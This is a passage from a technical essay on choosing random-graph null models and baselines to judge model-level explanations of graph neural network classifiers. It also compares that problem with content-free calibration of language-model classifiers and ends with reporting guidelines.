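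A test of the averages can mislead on its own because it doesn't measure how much the scores overlap. Wang and Shen say that their explanation graphs score significantly higher than random graphs on average, and for Nonmutagen the gap of 0.068 is more than eight standard errors. But most random graphs still score near 1. Any claim of significance should therefore include the size of the gap and the amount of overlap.

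The corrected score needs an error margin too. For independent samples, the relative error of the shortfall ratio, $(1-p)/(1-b)$, is the square root of the sum of the squared relative errors of $1-p$ and $1-b$. For XGNN on Nonmutagen, $1-p$ is 0.009 with a standard error of 0.0026, and $1-b$ is 0.068 with a standard error of 0.0079. The ratio's relative error is therefore 31%, and the corrected score is 0.87 ± 0.04.

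That margin covers only the sampling of graphs from one generator. Another seed could give quite different graphs. For Nonmutagen, the reproduction's runs ranged from 0.330 to 1.000. A thousand graphs from one run are therefore closer to one observation of the method than to a thousand. Two reproductions of GNNBoundary, a related method that generates graphs near the border between two classes, give similar evidence. Bertrand et al. (2025), in *[RE] GNNBoundary*, found high variance between the published results and their own. Chatupanyachotikul et al. (2025), also titled *[RE] GNNBoundary*, found that the generated graphs lacked diversity and often covered only one region of the border.

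A permutation test can treat whole runs as the observations. Suppose a researcher has ten runs and ten batches of random graphs, each with its average score. If optimisation makes no difference, the labels "run" and "batch" are arbitrary, and there are 184,756 ways to divide the twenty averages into two labelled groups of ten. The test counts how many of these divisions give a gap at least as large as the real one. If every run scores higher than every batch, only the real division gives a gap that large, and the one-sided probability is 1 in 184,756. The Discussion runs might pass this test if the random batches all averaged 0.9887, so a gap of only 0.0002 could be highly significant.

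Vasilcoiu and colleagues illustrate each class with a graph that scored 1.0 where they could find one, and otherwise with a graph from the best of 100 runs. This is a sensible way to show what the method can do, but because they chose these graphs for their scores, the graphs should be compared with the best result from an equally large search through random graphs.

### The same idea in language models

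Researchers who work with language models had already used meaningless inputs to measure and correct a classifier's preference for one class. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied GPT-3, which can classify text from a few labelled examples in its prompt. One of their prompts contains a negative film comment, a positive one, and a new comment to label. When they replaced the new comment with "N/A", GPT-3 gave Positive a probability of 61.8%, whereas an unbiased classifier would give 50%.

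They traced such preferences to the model's bias towards labels that occur often in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. They correct for this by dividing each class's probability by its probability on the content-free input, then choosing the class with the largest result. Suppose a comment scores 60% Positive and 40% Negative. Dividing by the content-free probabilities of 61.8% and 38.2% gives 0.97 and 1.05, so the label changes to Negative.

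With two classes, this amounts to subtracting the baseline's log-odds from the input's and checking the sign. The threshold for Positive moves from 50% to 61.8%. On MUTAG, under the same rule, a graph would have to score above 0.932 to count as a nonmutagen.

Zhao and colleagues report that the correction improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. One of their results shows a larger gain, with the biggest GPT-3 model rising from 22.0% to 59.7% when it sorted texts into 14 topics without any examples. In a few tests the correction lowered accuracy by a point or two. They also found that subtracting the content-free probabilities, instead of dividing by them, worked better for generating text but worse for classifying it.

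The choice of content-free input affected how much the correction improved accuracy. On film reviews with one example in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% without correction. It rose to 69.1% with "the" as the content-free input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man." The main experiments averaged over "N/A", an empty string and a mask placeholder. The reviews have known labels, so researchers could compare these inputs by accuracy. An explanation graph has no known correct answer, so its baseline can't be chosen this way.

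Later tests were less favourable. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) applied the correction to 13 language tasks with Google's PaLM 2 models, using one example per class. Average accuracy rose from 75.16% to 77.83% with the large model but fell from 66.20% to 62.39% with the small one. The worst loss was the small model's drop from 81.20% to 56.86% on judging whether a sentence answers a question.

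Zhou and colleagues think that "N/A" is not content-free in that task. The prompt has one slot for the question and one for the sentence, and putting "N/A" in both creates a match that biases the model towards predicting that the sentence answers the question. The correction then removes a bias that real inputs never produced. Random words from the task's own texts did only slightly better, at 65.62%, perhaps because accidental relations among them also affect the prediction.

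Their alternative estimates the preference from real inputs by averaging the model's probabilities over a batch of unlabelled test examples. Correcting with that average raised overall accuracy to 74.41% for the small model and 81.09% for the large one. The exact margins deserve some caution because the researchers implemented the rival methods themselves. The method also works best when the classes are about equally common in the batch, since otherwise the average reflects real differences in class frequency as well as the model's bias.

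## Why do random graphs fall into one class?

In Motif and ColorConsistency, the classifier puts the random graphs in one class because they belong there. In MUTAG, no label for the random graphs is right or wrong. The classifier looks plainly wrong only on Is_Acyclic, and only if the random graphs have cycles.

### Do the random graphs have cycles?

The random graphs must have cycles if they have more than the 27 edges of a tree, which is a connected graph without cycles. Wang and Shen don't report how many edges their random graphs had, but one can calculate a minimum for Gabriel graphs, assuming that the 28 points fall uniformly at random in a square with sides of length 1. Two points at a distance $r$ share an edge if none of the other 26 falls in the circle between them, which has an area of $\pi r^2/4$. Each of the 26 misses the circle with a probability of at least $1-\pi r^2/4$ (more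 if part of the circle sticks out of the square). Averaging over the possible distances and multiplying by the 378 pairs of points gives

$$E[\text{edges}] \ge 378 \int_0^1 2r(\pi - 4r + r^2)\left(1-\frac{\pi r^2}{4}\right)^{26} dr \approx 43$$

where $2r(\pi-4r+r^2)$ is the probability density of the distance between two random points in the square. The average graph therefore has at least 16 edges more than a tree. The number varies with the positions of the points, but a graph that fell all the way to 27 should be very rare. If Wang and Shen's description of the random graphs is right, the classifier got most of them wrong.

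It can't have learned that graphs with many edges have cycles, either. The random graphs were much denser than the graphs in the dataset, which average 30.04 edges on 28.46 nodes, so that rule would have given the correct label.

The Is_Acyclic classifier may fail like this despite perfect test accuracy because it detects ends, meaning nodes with only one neighbour, instead of cycles. It has four message-passing layers, and its input has no node features. Every node in a ring has two neighbours, and so does a node in the middle of a long chain. If the chain's ends are more than four steps away, the classifier computes identical numbers for the two nodes. The chain's ends distinguish it from the ring, and every tree has at least two ends. A classifier could therefore score perfectly by detecting ends, as long as the cyclic graphs in its data had few of them. This one also pools by taking the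 maximum over all nodes, so a single end could determine its prediction, and a Gabriel graph can have ends as well as cycles. This explanation is a conjecture. Wang and Shen ran controlled tests of what their classifiers detect on MUTAG and on two of Motif's classes, but not on Is_Acyclic.

### Learning one class and treating the other as the rest

Wang and Shen take their explanation for MUTAG from *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021). Suppose graphs of one class contain figure A and graphs of the other contain figure B. A classifier doesn't need to learn both figures. It can output A's class by default and switch to the other class when it finds evidence of B, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the argument. An explanation method that searches for figure A will then fail, because the classifier doesn't use that figure.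 Wang and Shen call this the bias attribution issue, after the bias terms, the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums whatever the input.

The toy classifier from the nitromethane example is the clearest case of this problem because its non-mutagen logit is constant, so nothing in a graph can raise it.

*DT+GNN* (2022) reports an example from a graph network built from decision trees, which make its reasoning readable. The network was trained to tell graphs containing a house from graphs containing a cycle, but it learned to recognize only houses and treated cycles as "not houses". It would presumably classify a random graph without a house as a cycle graph, whether or not the graph contained the right cycle.

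For MUTAG, the main evidence is Wang and Shen's test with added nitro groups. They added five groups of three nodes to each starting graph of 5 to 10 nodes. Each group was either a nitro group or a random one, so the number of nitro groups could vary without changing the graph's size.

| Nitro groups | Average mutagen probability | Labelled mutagen, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0163 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.0349 | 35 |
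| 2 | 0.0814 | 83 |
| 3 | 0.2407 | 242 |
| 4 | 0.6002 | 604 |
| 5 | 0.9286 | 929 |

The classifier classifies almost every graph as a nonmutagen unless it contains enough nitro groups. Later groups have a larger effect than earlier ones. The first multiplies the odds of Mutagen by about 2.2, and the fifth multiplies them by about 8.7.

This is good evidence that nitro groups push a graph towards Mutagen, and it comes from a GNN that is also in the baseline table. But the classifier can't only be counting nitro groups. XGNN's explanation graph for Mutagen contains only one nitro group, yet XGNN's graphs averaged 0.986 on the same classifier, while random graphs with one nitro group averaged 0.035. This may be partly because the classifier, like the toy version, averages over all atoms. In graphs of 20 to 25 nodes, one nitro group makes up at most 15% of the nodes and five make up at least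 60%. A single group would count for much more in a very small graph.

Two of the four datasets that Wang and Shen list as having a "negative" default don't fit the idea that the default class is for graphs without evidence. In ColorConsistency, the evidence for Inconsistent is an edge of the wrong colour, and GNNInterpreter's explanation graph for that class has the wrong colour on every edge. Randomly coloured graphs have dozens of such edges, and this evidence is why they are classified as Inconsistent.

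Cyclicity may be similar. Wang and Shen list the cycle of mixed colours as the feature that makes the classifier confident of Acyclic, and randomly coloured graphs would have many such cycles. The classifier may well be responding to the presence of these cycles, even though the name "Acyclic" suggests an absence. That leaves MUTAG and perhaps Is_Acyclic as examples of a true default.

### Is a graph without a pattern an explanation?

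GNNInterpreter's graph for Nonmutagen scores 1.000, and Wang and Shen say it has no special pattern. They count this as a success. If the classifier has no pattern for the class, a faithful explanation shouldn't show one, and the lack of a pattern alerts the user to the bias attribution issue.

Vasilcoiu and colleagues instead judge the graphs by how well they match the dataset. By that standard, a graph without a pattern is a poor explanation of Nonmutagen however high it scores, since a chemist can't learn from it what nonmutagens have in common.

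These views conflict less than they seem to, because one is about the classifier and the other is about the class. Still, Wang and Shen's reading needs more support than they give it. With two classes, the probability depends only on the mutagen logit minus the nonmutagen logit. Evidence for Nonmutagen and a lack of evidence for Mutagen both lower this difference, so we can't distinguish them from the probability alone. To show that the classifier has no evidence for Nonmutagen, Wang and Shen would have to show that nothing lowers the difference much below its level for ordinary random graphs. This requires logits, because the Nonmutagen probability is already near 1 for most random graphs and can barely rise, but Wang and Shen compare only probabilities with the random baseline.

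The nitro test only adds evidence for Mutagen to graphs that the classifier already labels nonmutagens. The reverse test would attach a candidate structure, such as a ring of carbon atoms, to graphs with five nitro groups to see whether it lowers the mutagen score more than a random group of the same size does. If it did, the classifier would have evidence for Nonmutagen that the explanation graph missed.

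Wang and Shen note that the Nonmutagen graph contains no oxygen. They don't report how often random graphs of the same size have no oxygen, so it's unclear whether this is a meaningful pattern. If such graphs are common, the search probably just ended on an ordinary random graph. If they are rare, the method found "avoid oxygen", which fits the nitro test well.

To call such a graph uninformative, we only need to show that a random graph would have served equally well. On MUTAG, judging by the score, about 93 in 100 random graphs would have. Wang and Shen may be right about the classifier, but their evidence comes from the random baseline and the nitro test, and someone who ran only those two checks would have reached the same diagnosis without generating an explanation graph.

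### Exceptions, size and density

Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, attribute this kind of behaviour to the lack of a category for exceptions. A classifier learns both what is and what is not an instance of each class, and without such a category, it has to pick the last remaining class once it has ruled out the others.

Their remedy was to add a class for exceptions. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with an extra class of random-noise images. In one series they compared 12 training sets with and without noise, averaging 50 runs for each. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, usually by a percentage point or two, and the networks mistook at most about 5 photographs in 10,000 for noise. The extra class therefore did almost no harm to the classification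 of photographs. But the test set contained no noise images, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably the networks recognize noise, or which classes they assign it to when there is no extra class.

Two of the graph classifiers already have such a class, but only one of them handles random graphs well, possibly because of how Wang and Shen built the training graphs. To make each graph for Motif's class Others, they removed a random edge from one of the four figures and attached the figure to an ordinary graph. The classifier therefore had to learn to reject incomplete figures, and it assigns more than 99.8% of the probability for random graphs to Others.

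For Shape, the Others graphs were Gilbert graphs of 8 to 32 nodes with an edge probability between 0.2 and 1. With 30 nodes, even the lowest probability gives 87 edges on average. A Gabriel graph on 30 points can't have more than 84, because its edges never cross, and the calculation used for Is_Acyclic gives a minimum average of about 47. So the random graphs were much sparser than the Others graphs of that size in the training data, and about as dense as a grid, since a five-by-six grid has 49 edges. This fits the baseline for Shape, where more than a third of the probability went to Grid and Lollipop instead of Others.

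Density isn't the only cue. A 30-node star has 29 edges and a 30-node wheel has 58. The random graphs have edge counts between these, yet both classes scored zero. Stars and wheels have a hub connected to every other node, which random points almost never produce. Wang and Shen ran no experiment that varied density while holding the rest of the graph fixed, so the density explanation for Shape is an inference from how they built the data.

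Size works differently from density, and its effect depends on the pooling step. The classifiers for MUTAG, Cyclicity, Motif and Shape average the nodes' numbers. If one treats two separate copies of a graph as a single graph, the average stays the same and so does every class probability. These classifiers therefore can't respond to size itself, only to features that tend to change with it. The ColorConsistency classifier adds up the nodes' numbers instead, so two copies would double the pooled values and could change the label.

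The Reddit classifier also pools by averaging, so if small random graphs resemble discussions because of their size, the effect must be indirect. It could come from the number of replies that the busiest users receive, since no user in a graph of 50 nodes can have hundreds of neighbours.

Averaging also suggests a simpler reason why random graphs fall into one class. An average over 50 independent nodes has about a seventh of the standard deviation of a single node. Neighbouring nodes in a GNN aren't independent, so the real reduction is smaller, but random graphs made by one rule should still have similar pooled values. If these values cluster on one side of the boundary between two classes, nearly all the graphs get the same label, even if the classifier has no default class. A different rule for making the graphs could move the cluster across the boundary.

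### Noise images that all become birds

Image classifiers also tend to put random noise into one class. Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and gave them images from outside their classes, expecting the labels to be roughly random. A network with only cat and dog classes labeled every random-noise image a cat. A network for planes and dogs labeled 99.7% of them planes. A network with all ten classes labeled nearly all of them birds.

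For real photographs, the labels partly followed resemblance. The cat-dog network classified 72.5% of horses as dogs, and the plane-dog network classified 95.1% of ships as planes. But the cat-dog network also classified 93.1% of ships and 91.9% of planes as cats, though ships and planes have no obvious similarity to cats except that neither is a dog.

A classifier can have a default class without a bias term to account for it. Dai's first guess was close to the bias attribution idea. If noise contains none of the features that the network detects, the weighted sum in the last layer should be near zero, and the class with the largest bias term should win. When he checked, bird did not have the largest bias term, and the weighted sum for noise was not small. Wang and Shen infer the issue on MUTAG from the classifier's behavior and do not report its bias terms, so the same check might be worth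 making there.

He then retrained the network from different starting weights and tried other architectures, including VGG-16, an older and simpler design. The networks still classified the noise images as birds. This suggests that the training data is the cause, but he couldn't say what was special about the bird images. They didn't stand out when he clustered the original images. Perhaps many of them have noisy backgrounds, but he didn't test this.

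### Drifting towards a constant

Perhaps the output drifts towards a constant as inputs become less familiar. The natural candidate is the best guess that a classifier could make without looking at the input. If a share $f_c$ of the training examples belongs to class $c$, and the classifier gives the same probabilities $q_c$ to every input, its average training loss is

$$-\sum_c f_c \ln q_c$$

This is lowest when $q_c = f_c$. A classifier that defaulted to this guess would predict the class frequencies of its training data for random graphs.

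The published baselines mostly contradict that. Judging by the published accuracy and F1 scores, roughly two-thirds of MUTAG's molecules are mutagens, so Mutagen should get a probability of about 0.67 on random graphs, but it gets 0.068. Wang and Shen chose the labels for Motif, Shape and ColorConsistency at random, so the classes in each dataset are about equally common. Yet Others gets almost all the probability in Motif, and Inconsistent gets 0.983 in ColorConsistency.

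The scores are also too extreme for a drift towards the class frequencies, which would give all random graphs similar, middling scores. On MUTAG, nearly every random graph scores close to 0 or 1. Is_Acyclic comes closest to the expected pattern, since many of its random graphs got an intermediate probability of being cyclic. The outputs could instead drift towards a different constant, such as the output that the bias terms alone would produce, but that version failed Dai's check on images.

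### A preference before training

A network can also favour one class before training. In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) studied networks with random weights that sort strings of $n$ bits into two classes. They proved that the class usually stays the same after large changes to the input. In their simulations, it took about $n/3$ random bit flips to change the class, or roughly 333 for a string of 1,000 bits. If each string had its own random class, two flips would be enough on average.

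This result is about changing one string step by step, but their setup also has a consequence for unrelated strings. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so every hidden unit has a positive average output. The next layer multiplies these averages by its random weights and adds them up, which produces an offset that is the same for every input and favours one class. For a very wide network without bias terms, the outputs for two unrelated strings have a correlation of $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, with one hidden layer, and about 0.49 with two. The probability that both strings get the same class is

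$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. That comes to 60% with one hidden layer and 66% with two, instead of 50%, so the preference grows with depth.

Training could remove this preference on real inputs, where the labels correct it, but leave it in place on inputs unlike any training example. De Palma and colleagues offer limited support for this. They trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that the distance from an image to the nearest input with a different label still grew with image size as the theory for untrained networks predicts. However, they did not test whether noise keeps the class it had before training. All of this evidence comes from fully connected networks, and a GNN's message passing and pooling might strengthen or weaken the effect.

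If the random starting weights chose the default class, another training run would often choose a different one. In Dai's CIFAR-10 experiments the default class was bird in every run, which counts against this explanation for that dataset. There is little evidence for the graph classifiers, because Wang and Shen trained only one per dataset. They observed that the default tends to be the negative class, but this doesn't rule out chance. In Motif, ColorConsistency and Shape, the negative class is the right answer for a random graph. The other three datasets have two, two and three classes, so a random choice would pick the negative class in all three with probability 1/12.

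A direct test would be to train the MUTAG classifier 20 times from different starting weights and give every version the same 1,000 random graphs. If the graphs fell into Nonmutagen each time, the cause would lie in the data or the architecture. If the class changed between runs, the starting weights would be the more likely cause. The runs would have to reach similar accuracy. The five MUTAG classifiers that Vasilcoiu and colleagues trained from scratch varied so much in accuracy that a change of class among them might only mean that some had learned the task and others hadn't.

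## Which random graphs make a fair comparison?

The baseline of 0.068 for Mutagen comes from Gabriel graphs of about 18 nodes. Wang and Shen's nitro-group experiment gives a second, lower baseline of 0.0163 for the same classifier, the average for graphs of 20 to 25 nodes without added nitro groups. The probability that a random graph matches an explanation graph scoring near 1 is 0.07 by the first baseline and 0.017 by the second, and only the second is below the customary threshold of 0.05.

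Both baselines are legitimate, but they suit different questions. A baseline shows how the classifier scores graphs that share certain properties with the explanation graph and are otherwise random. In *Quantifying randomness in real networks*, Orsini, Mitrović Dankulov and colleagues (2015) describe how to test whether property Y accounts for property X in networks in general. They generate random graphs that all have Y and check whether X is typical of them. If it isn't, Y doesn't account for X, though some other property might. For a graph classifier, X is a high class probability. Orsini and colleagues argue that no choice of Y is uniquely right, so researchers should use a series of null models.

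### What each null model tests

| Null model | What the random graphs share with the explanation graph | Account of a high score that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gilbert graph | Number of nodes; number of edges on average | Most graphs of this size and density score high |
| Fixed number of edges | Number of nodes and edges exactly | The same, with no variation in density |
| Gabriel graph | Number of nodes | Most connected graphs with links between near neighbours score high |
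| Degree-preserving rewiring | Each node's degree (its number of edges) | The degrees are enough |
| Shuffled features | All edges; the number of nodes or edges of each type | The shape and the mix of types are enough |
| Random valid molecules | Chemical rules, plus any size limit | Most plausible molecules score high |
| Generator before optimisation | The explanation method's settings and size limit | The method would score high without searching |

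Wang and Shen chose not to fix the number of edges in GNNInterpreter's generator because they wanted the method to learn that number. This objection doesn't apply to a baseline, because the explanation graph already exists by then and its edges can be counted.

Gilbert graphs and graphs with a fixed number of edges are both loose null models because their nodes all have roughly similar degrees. *Learning Features of Network Structures Using Graphlets* (2018) notes that degrees vary much more in many real networks, and compares the fixed-edge model with one that keeps the number of incoming and outgoing edges at every node. The choice of model would matter for the Reddit classifier, whose Question-Answer explanations contain a few users with many replies. Ordinary random graphs rarely have such hubs, so the explanations may beat the baseline only because they do.

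Degree-preserving rewiring can test this. It repeatedly picks two edges and swaps their ends, so that a–b and c–d become a–d and c–b, and every node keeps its degree. If rewired Question-Answer graphs still scored high, hubs alone would explain the score. One can also rewire real graphs from the target class to see how much of their score remains.

Shuffling features does the reverse, keeping the edges and moving the elements or colours between nodes. *Quantifying the Alignment of Graph and Features in Deep Learning* (2019) gradually randomised a dataset's edges and node features, each separately, to see how far a graph convolutional network depends on the match between them. Randomising them separately would also help with explanations, since randomising both at once can't show which mattered.

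For molecules, the random graphs should also follow basic chemistry. Four of MUTAG's seven elements are halogens, which normally form one bond. If Wang and Shen drew the elements with equal probability, more than half of the atoms in their baseline were halogens, in graphs where the average atom has about three bonds. Hardly any of these graphs could be molecules, and an explanation might beat them just because it looks more like a molecule. A better null model would be an untrained XGNN generator that runs without using the classifier and undoes every step that breaks the valency rule. Yuan and colleagues warn that graphs built under this rule may still not be real compounds.

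Comparing explanations with graphs sampled from the generator before optimisation shows what the search added, but the two sets may differ in density. If GNNInterpreter started with a probability of one half for every edge, a 20-node graph would have 95 edges on average. The comparison therefore also needs random graphs with the same density as the explanations.

A null model can also match one of the classes. Wang and Shen built Shape's Others class from Gilbert graphs. If they had drawn their random graphs the same way, the classifier should have put nearly all of them in Others, and the baseline for Lollipop would have been close to 0 instead of 0.214.

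### Size and density in the published baselines

Wang and Shen matched the average number of nodes in each dataset but not the number of edges. For large Gabriel graphs, *On the Expected Maximum Degree of Gabriel and Yao Graphs* (2009) gives an average of about two edges per node. A theorem in *Explicit laws of large numbers for random nearest-neighbour type graphs* implies that, under a technical condition, this limit is the same however the points are distributed. For smaller graphs with uniformly scattered points, the earlier calculation for Is_Acyclic gives a minimum.

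| Dataset | Nodes | Average edges in the dataset | Minimum average edges in the Gabriel graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 18 | 19.79 | about 26 |
| Is_Acyclic | 28 | 30.04 | about 43 |
| Shape | 30 | 71.86 | about 47 |
| ColorConsistency | 52 | 69.06 | about 86 |
| Cyclicity | 52 | 52.76 | about 86 |
| Motif | 57 | 77.36 | about 95 |

The random graphs were probably too dense for every dataset except Shape. The gap is largest for Cyclicity, where the random graphs had over 60% more edges than the real ones. Gilbert graphs could match Cyclicity's density, but six or seven of their 52 nodes would have no edges. A simple way to match both density and connectedness is to build a random tree and add random edges until the edge count matches, although this makes some graphs more likely than others.

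The explanation graphs also differ in size from the baseline. With their 20-node limit, Vasilcoiu and colleagues mostly got smaller graphs than the baseline's. But with the latest version of the code, their explanation graphs for Motif had 80 to 100 nodes, more than the baseline's 57.

Such a mismatch can make the baseline too high or too low. If a classifier follows ColorConsistency's rule perfectly, a random graph with a single edge has a one-in-six chance of being classified as Consistent, because only one of the six possible edge colours is right. A connected random graph of 52 nodes has practically no chance. If the explanation graphs are very small, a baseline from 52-node graphs is therefore too low for Consistent and too high for Inconsistent. Size also matters for classifiers that average over a graph's nodes, since a single nitro group counts for more in a small graph.

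When the random graphs are made smaller, their density has to be matched too, either by keeping the same edge probability or by keeping the same number of edges per node. A Gilbert graph with 52 nodes and an average of 53 edges has an edge probability of 0.04 and contains 1.4 triangles on average. With 20 nodes, the average falls to 0.07 triangles if the edge probability stays the same, but is 1.3 if the graph keeps about one edge per node. A classifier that relies on short cycles could give these two sets of 20-node graphs very different scores. The safest choice is to match the explanation graph's number of nodes and edges.

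Some explanation papers already match one of these properties. *Self-Explainable Temporal Graph Networks based on Graph Information Bottleneck* (2024) compares explanations of single predictions with random sets of nodes, each as large as the size limit allows. Two of the five existing methods it tested did worse than the random sets.

*GIN-Graph* (2025) builds density into the score of a model-level explanation instead. It introduces a validation score

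$$v = \sqrt[3]{s \cdot p \cdot d}$$

where $s$ is the similarity to the class's average embedding, $p$ is the class probability and $d$ measures how well the graph's average degree fits the real graphs of that class. Two meaningless explanations for MUTAG's nonmutagen class got values close to 0, and a valid one got 0.63. This penalises graphs of the wrong density, but it doesn't replace a baseline. Random graphs of the right density would do well on $d$, and for Nonmutagen most random graphs may do well on $p$ too, so $v$ needs a random baseline of its own.

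### One molecule under three null models

For example, an explanation method might produce a graph of six atoms, numbered 1 to 6. Atoms 1, 2 and 3 form one triangle, atoms 4, 5 and 6 form another, and a bond joins atoms 3 and 4. Atoms 3 and 4 are nitrogens and the others are carbons. A researcher might conclude from this graph that the classifier responds to triangles.

The first null model is a Gilbert graph. The original has 7 bonds out of 15 possible pairs, so the edge probability is about 0.47. To make the draw repeatable, we read the decimals of π two digits at a time (14, 15, 92 and so on), assign the numbers to the pairs in order from 1–2 to 5–6, and add a bond whenever the number is below 47. This gives ten bonds: 1–2, 1–3, 1–6, 2–5, 2–6, 3–4, 3–5, 3–6, 4–5 and 4–6. Only about a fifth of random draws at this edge probability have exactly seven bonds.

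Degree-preserving rewiring can replace bonds 1–2 and 5–6 with 1–5 and 2–6, which gives a ring of six atoms with a bond across the middle. Shuffling the elements keeps the original bonds but can move the nitrogens to positions 1 and 5.

| Property | Original | Gilbert | Rewired | Shuffled elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbons and nitrogens | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| Bonds | 7 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
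| Degrees of atoms 1 to 6 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 4, 3, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| Triangles | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Bonds on the two nitrogens | 3 and 3 | 4 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Nitrogens bonded to each other | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The Gilbert graph has more triangles than the original, and one of its nitrogens exceeds the usual valency of three. If this graph scored differently from the original, the cause could be the density, the triangles or the nitrogen. The other two graphs are easier to interpret because each differs less from the original.

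The question about triangles can be answered without running a classifier. In both the original and the rewired graph, every carbon has one carbon neighbour and one nitrogen neighbour, and every nitrogen has two carbon neighbours and one nitrogen neighbour. A message-passing GNN with any number of layers therefore computes the same values for every carbon in both graphs, and likewise for every nitrogen, so the pooled values and class probabilities are identical. The researcher's conclusion would be wrong, since the score stays the same when both triangles disappear. *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions* (2022) also gives a pair of graphs that no message-passing GNN can distinguish, although only one contains a triangle.

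A single rewired graph is only one draw from the 54 ways to connect the six atoms so that each keeps its degree (counted by hand). Six of these graphs have two triangles, 24 have one and 24 have none. The six with two triangles are the original graph with its carbons renumbered, so one "random" graph in nine is the explanation graph itself.

### Loose and strict null models

A loose null model can make almost any structure look special. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that neural networks wired like a real nervous system seemed to have an advantage over random networks that matched only their overall statistics. The advantage disappeared when the random networks also kept the number of incoming and outgoing connections at every node. This held for five rewired networks, each trained from three random starting points.

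Rewiring can be a demanding test on large graphs. *Two-Sample Testing for Random Graphs without Vertex Correspondence* (2026) compares protein graphs with copies in which 5% of the edges were rewired, and the swaps removed about a quarter of the triangles. But on small graphs, rewiring may change nothing. Orsini and colleagues illustrate their null models with a triangle that has a fourth node attached to one corner. Its degrees are 3, 2, 2 and 1, and no other graph on those nodes has the same degrees. Nitromethane has the same problem. In such cases, every random graph is a copy of the explanation, so the baseline-corrected score is 0 however good the explanation is.

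*Neighborhood Structure Configuration Models* (Stamm et al., 2022) provides a null model with adjustable strictness. The model gives every node a starting colour, such as one for its chemical element, then repeatedly recolours each node according to its own colour and those of its neighbours. After $d$ rounds, a node's colour describes its surroundings up to $d$ steps away. The model swaps edges only if this leaves every node's colour unchanged. Without starting colours, using $d = 1$ is the same as ordinary degree-preserving rewiring. With more rounds, the random graphs resemble the original more closely and vary less.

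For a GNN, the comparison becomes pointless once the null model is strict enough. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) proves that a GNN with $d$ layers can't distinguish nodes that have the same colour after $d$ rounds of colour refinement. A null model that preserves the colours to that depth must therefore reproduce the explanation's score exactly. Graph convolutional networks need one more round, because they scale each message by the degrees of both nodes. The MUTAG classifier is a graph convolutional network with three layers, so the comparison becomes pointless at a depth of 4.

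Below the limit, a researcher could measure the baseline at depths 1, 2 and 3 to find the smallest depth at which random graphs score as high as the explanation. If degrees and elements were enough, the classifier could give that score without any larger structure. If the baseline stayed low until depth 3, the score would depend on how atoms are arranged several bonds apart. Random graphs at depth 4 would still be useful for testing the software, because any difference in their scores beyond rounding would reveal an error.

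### Listing every possible graph

When an explanation graph is very small, one can score every alternative of the same size instead of sampling. Yuan and colleagues did this, at least in effect, when they reported that XGNN's three-node "cyclic" graph scored 0.7544, the highest of any three-node graph. The nodes carry no labels, so there are only four three-node graphs: one with no edges, one with a single edge, a path and a triangle. XGNN always joins a new node to the existing graph, so it could have produced only the path or the triangle.

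The full list shows that the search couldn't have done better within its size limit, which a random sample can't guarantee. But choosing the better of two graphs is little evidence that a search works well. XGNN's two-node graphs for Is_Acyclic are a more extreme case. Only one connected graph has two nodes, so a baseline of connected graphs of the same size would contain only that graph.

There are 21 connected graphs with five nodes, 853 with seven and about 11.7 million with ten. If each node can be one of seven elements, the five-node graphs have at most 21 × 7⁵, or 352,947, versions, which a small classifier could still score. The counts also depend on whether the nodes are numbered. Including disconnected graphs, the triangle is one of four three-node graphs without numbering but one of eight with it, because the single edge and the path can each be placed in three ways.

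*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar search as its "random" baseline. The search tries combinations of deleted and added edges, up to a set number of each, until the classifier's label changes. According to the paper, this doesn't scale to larger graphs. Even in a graph with 20 nodes and 20 edges, there are about 2.7 million ways to delete two edges and add two others.

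### Choosing and reporting several baselines

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) calls its choice of null model "one of the most consequential decisions" in the work. Its controls include shuffled features, degree-preserving rewiring, and random labels matched on both degree and gene activity. Its strictest test requires the real result to beat the 95th percentile of scores under every null model.

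That test needs care with explanation graphs. For Nonmutagen, the 95th percentile of the random probabilities is already close to 1, so the comparison would have to use log-odds. And if one of the null models preserves everything that the classifier can detect, no explanation can pass. It is more informative to report each baseline separately, along these lines:

1. Record each explanation graph's number of nodes, edges and features of each type, and whether it is connected. Draw random graphs to match it, instead of using the dataset's averages for all explanations.
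2. Start with two baselines for every class: graphs with the same number of nodes and edges, and samples from the generator before optimisation. Give the first set the same mix of features.
3. Add null models for specific rival accounts. Use rewiring if the degrees might explain the score, shuffled features if the shape might, and valid molecules if chemical plausibility might.
4. Choose the null models before looking at the scores, and report all of them. Otherwise a researcher can keep the one that the explanation beats most easily.
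5. Check what each null model changes. *Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes* (2026) found that rewiring changed the property it was meant to change by 0.0078 on average, and another property by only 0.00005. For explanation graphs, count how many of the random graphs are different from one another and how many still contain the supposed pattern.
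6. If there are few possible graphs, list them all and state whether the count treats nodes as numbered.
7. Publish the code, the random seeds and the rules for edges and features. For rewiring, also report the number of swaps. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (2016) shows that the results can also depend on whether the random graphs may have repeated edges or edges from a node to itself, so state that too.

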